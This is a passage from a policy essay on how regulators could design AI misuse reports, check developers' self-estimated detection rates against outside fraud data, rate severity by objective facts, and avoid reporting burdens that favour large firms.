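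Some of the fields make it harder to copy text from one report to the next. A developer can't copy the outcome of a test that it promised in the previous report, and a regulator can compare the argument against the conclusion in January's report with the one in July's to see whether the developer reconsidered it. But the format isn't enough on its own, because drug companies take their reports seriously partly because an assessor reads them and sends questions. Without someone in that role, critics of periodic reports would probably be right that event reports alone would be a better use of everyone's time.

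### Selective counting

A developer could also look for misuse only where it expects to find little. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The estimated share of campaigns found is meant to correct for this, but in the example the developer makes that estimate itself.

The regulator could check the estimate against outside reports, much as the Amiens researchers compared two lists of kidney injuries. If banks and police had traced 50 fraud campaigns to a developer's model and only 15 were on the developer's own list, its share would be about 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 43%. That would be enough to reject a claim of 75%. Collecting the 50 cases would be difficult because scam victims usually can't tell whose model wrote the messages, so investigators would have to find out from a seized computer or a payment record.

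The regulator can also reduce the incentive to hide cases by responding to their severity, as *The Watchtower Imperative* recommends, because a developer would gain less by keeping its total low. But the developer would then have a reason to classify its cases as minor, so the severity rating should be based on facts such as the number of victims, the money lost and the kind of target, rather than chosen by the developer.

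### The advantage to large firms

Gailmard and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for regulation to protect themselves from potential competitors, and a misuse reporting requirement could serve that purpose. If a report costs $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion and 10% for one with $20 million.

A misuse rule could copy California's revenue threshold of $500 million, but misusers could then move to developers below it. It would be better for small developers to file a short annual form covering only use, confirmed cases and signals. Any developer, whatever its size, would have to file the full report once its model reached a listed level of ability in an area such as hacking. A small developer that lets people download its models would have to write "unknown" in many fields, and the form should allow that answer but not a zero in its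 place.

Regulators should also be careful about who designs the form. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the Frontier Model Forum or regulators could produce standard templates. The Forum has the expertise, but the six companies in its information-sharing programme would write a form that suited their own logging systems and legal departments. A regulator could start from their draft and ask a few smaller developers to fill it in before making the form compulsory.
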